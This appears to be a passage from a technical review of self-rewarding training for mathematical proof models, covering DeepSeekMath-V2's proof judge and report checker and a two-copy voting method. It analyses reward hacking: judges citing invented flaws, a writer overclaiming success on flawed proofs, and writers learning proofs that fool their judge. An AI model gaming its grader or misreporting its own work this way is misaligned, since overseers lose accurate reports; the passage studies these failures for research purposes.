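A proof has no final answer to check against an answer key, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with human grades in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 proof problems from competitions, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, one with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0. They then trained a judge model to write a report that lists any flaws in a proof and ends with a score $s'$. The judge's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the human grade.

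A proof judge can still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a report checker, a model that judges whether the flaws listed in a report exist and justify the score. They trained the checker on mathematicians' ratings of earlier reports and multiplied the proof judge's reward by the checker's rating. The average rating of reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. These ratings came from the same checker used to train the proof judge, so part of the rise may reflect reports that earned higher ratings without being better.

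The writer's reward came from the proof judge. Shao and colleagues also wanted the writer to assess its own proofs, but when they asked it to do both in one response, it tended to claim success even where the proof judge easily found flaws. They made accurate self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,m\,(1-|s'-s|).$$

Here $s$ is the proof judge's score, $s'$ is the writer's score for its own proof, and $m$ is a rating of the writer's report on itself. The table gives the reward when that report is flawless ($m=1$).

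| Proof judge's score | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the writer gets the highest reward when its self-score matches the proof judge's score, and a better proof always gets a higher reward than a candid report on a worse one. The self-score never sets the reward for the proof, so the writer gains nothing by approving its own work. But if the proof judge misses a flaw, the writer gets the highest reward by scoring the proof as if the flaw weren't there.

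Shao and colleagues alternated between training a proof judge and a proof writer. In each iteration, they trained the judge first, then started the writer from a copy of it. They then combined both abilities in one model, which became the starting point for the next iteration's judge. Training the writer therefore couldn't make its current judge more lenient, though it could still teach the writer to produce proofs that fool that judge.

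As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the proof judge needed new graded examples. Human grading was slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it. The proof judge reads each new proof many times. Whenever a reading reports a flaw, the report checker examines that report several times and decides by majority whether it is valid. If enough of the lowest-scoring reports are valid, the proof gets their score. If no reading finds a valid flaw, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs are either graded by a human or dropped from the dataset.

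If each reading has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 16 readings will all miss it 19% of the time, and 64 readings will almost never all miss it. But a proof with a flaw that the judge can't detect gets a score of 1 on every reading, and the next proof judge learns to accept it.

This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two iterations. Shao and colleagues checked the labels and found that they aligned well with expert judgment, but didn't report the rate of agreement. That rate would have been useful, because these two iterations are the best available test of whether a strong judge can keep learning from its own labels.

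The final model's results provide some indirect evidence of how accurate its self-scores were. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and used the reports from those checks to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the top proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the unsolved problems the model had usually found the real flaws in its own proofs.

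Expert review therefore supported the self-scores on new and difficult proofs. But the review covered only one proof for each of 24 problems, and each proof had been selected through a long search, so it can't show how often the proof judge accepts a wrong proof during ordinary training. Some of the paper's other results depend on the proof judge alone. For example, proofs of 31 shortlisted olympiad problems improved as the model revised them up to seven times, but the final proof judge scored them, so a proof with an error missed in both roles would count as a success.

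### Two copies voting together

Tan and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their remedy, an answer to the noise, coupling and skew they had measured, trains two copies of a model on different halves of the questions. Each copy writes eight solutions to a question, and all 16 go into one vote. A solution's reward is

$$r=(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,h,$$

where $q$ is the share of solutions with the same answer, $h$ is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$ is larger when the copies are more confident in the majority. The method leaves some solutions out of the update, especially when confidence is low. At the end it merges the two sets of weights into one model.

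Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.5% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with Tan and colleagues' method, compared with 35.3% for the best other self-rewarding method and 38.9% for training on true answers. Tan and colleagues report these gaps in relative terms, as 6.2% and 3.6%, but the differences are 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. Several of the benchmarks are very small, but the order was the same on MATH-500, where their method scored 77.5%, the other self-rewarding method 74.5% and training on true answers 79.1%. Accuracy with their method kept rising as the training set grew from 8,000 to over a million samples, without the late decline that He and colleagues found with ordinary majority voting.

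The formula doesn't correct a mistake that both copies make. If 60% of the solutions share a wrong answer, 30% have the right one and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the wrong answer gets a reward of 0.84 and the right one gets 0.12. The copies start out identical, so the formula can help only if their separate training data leads them to make different mistakes. CREAM has the same limit, since it checks scores against the previous round's model.

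Leaving out solutions helped less than Tan and colleagues suggest. The method kept nearly as many solutions when the majority answer was wrong (an average of 11.3 out of 16) as when it was right (12.0). On questions where the majority answer was wrong, reward noise fell from 65.5% to 50.5%, so about half of the reward was still wrong.

### What each remedy takes from outside

The remedies can be roughly ordered by the outside information their judges need. The table also lists the Countdown runs by He and colleagues, in which models checked their own arithmetic without labels.

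| Study | Outside information for the judge | Judge's accuracy on the model's new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | answer key | followed during training for one model |
| Yang and colleagues | answer key | measured after training |
| Singh and colleagues | program tests | measured indirectly, by its choice among new programs |
| Shao and colleagues | expert grades at first, then many extra readings | experts reviewed the final proofs; no figure for the automatic labels |
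| Dash and colleagues | labelled verdicts, and checklists from another model | not reported |
| Tan and colleagues | none; a second copy of the same model | measured throughout training |
| He and colleagues | none; a task that is easy to check | measured throughout training |

The judges whose accuracy has been measured best are mostly those that needed help least, because they score problems that have an answer key or a set of tests. The key or tests can reward the writer directly on those problems, so a trained judge is mainly useful later, on problems without them. To test self-rewarding properly, researchers would need to train a judge this way, then remove the key or tests and let the model continue training on its own scores while someone else keeps marking the results. Chen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues did not run this test. In all three studies, the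 key or tests kept correcting the judge until training ended.

The models in He and colleagues' study trained without an answer key, but only on simple arithmetic. The two copies in Tan and colleagues' method worked on harder problems, and the measurements show how many wrong rewards remained when the majority was wrong.

None of the seven studies measured scores for individual reasoning steps. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest, because its proof judge has to identify the flaws in an argument and the report checker has to confirm them. Its last two iterations are also the closest anyone has come to the missing test on difficult reasoning. Expert grades for a few hundred randomly chosen proofs from those iterations would show how accurate the automatic labels were.
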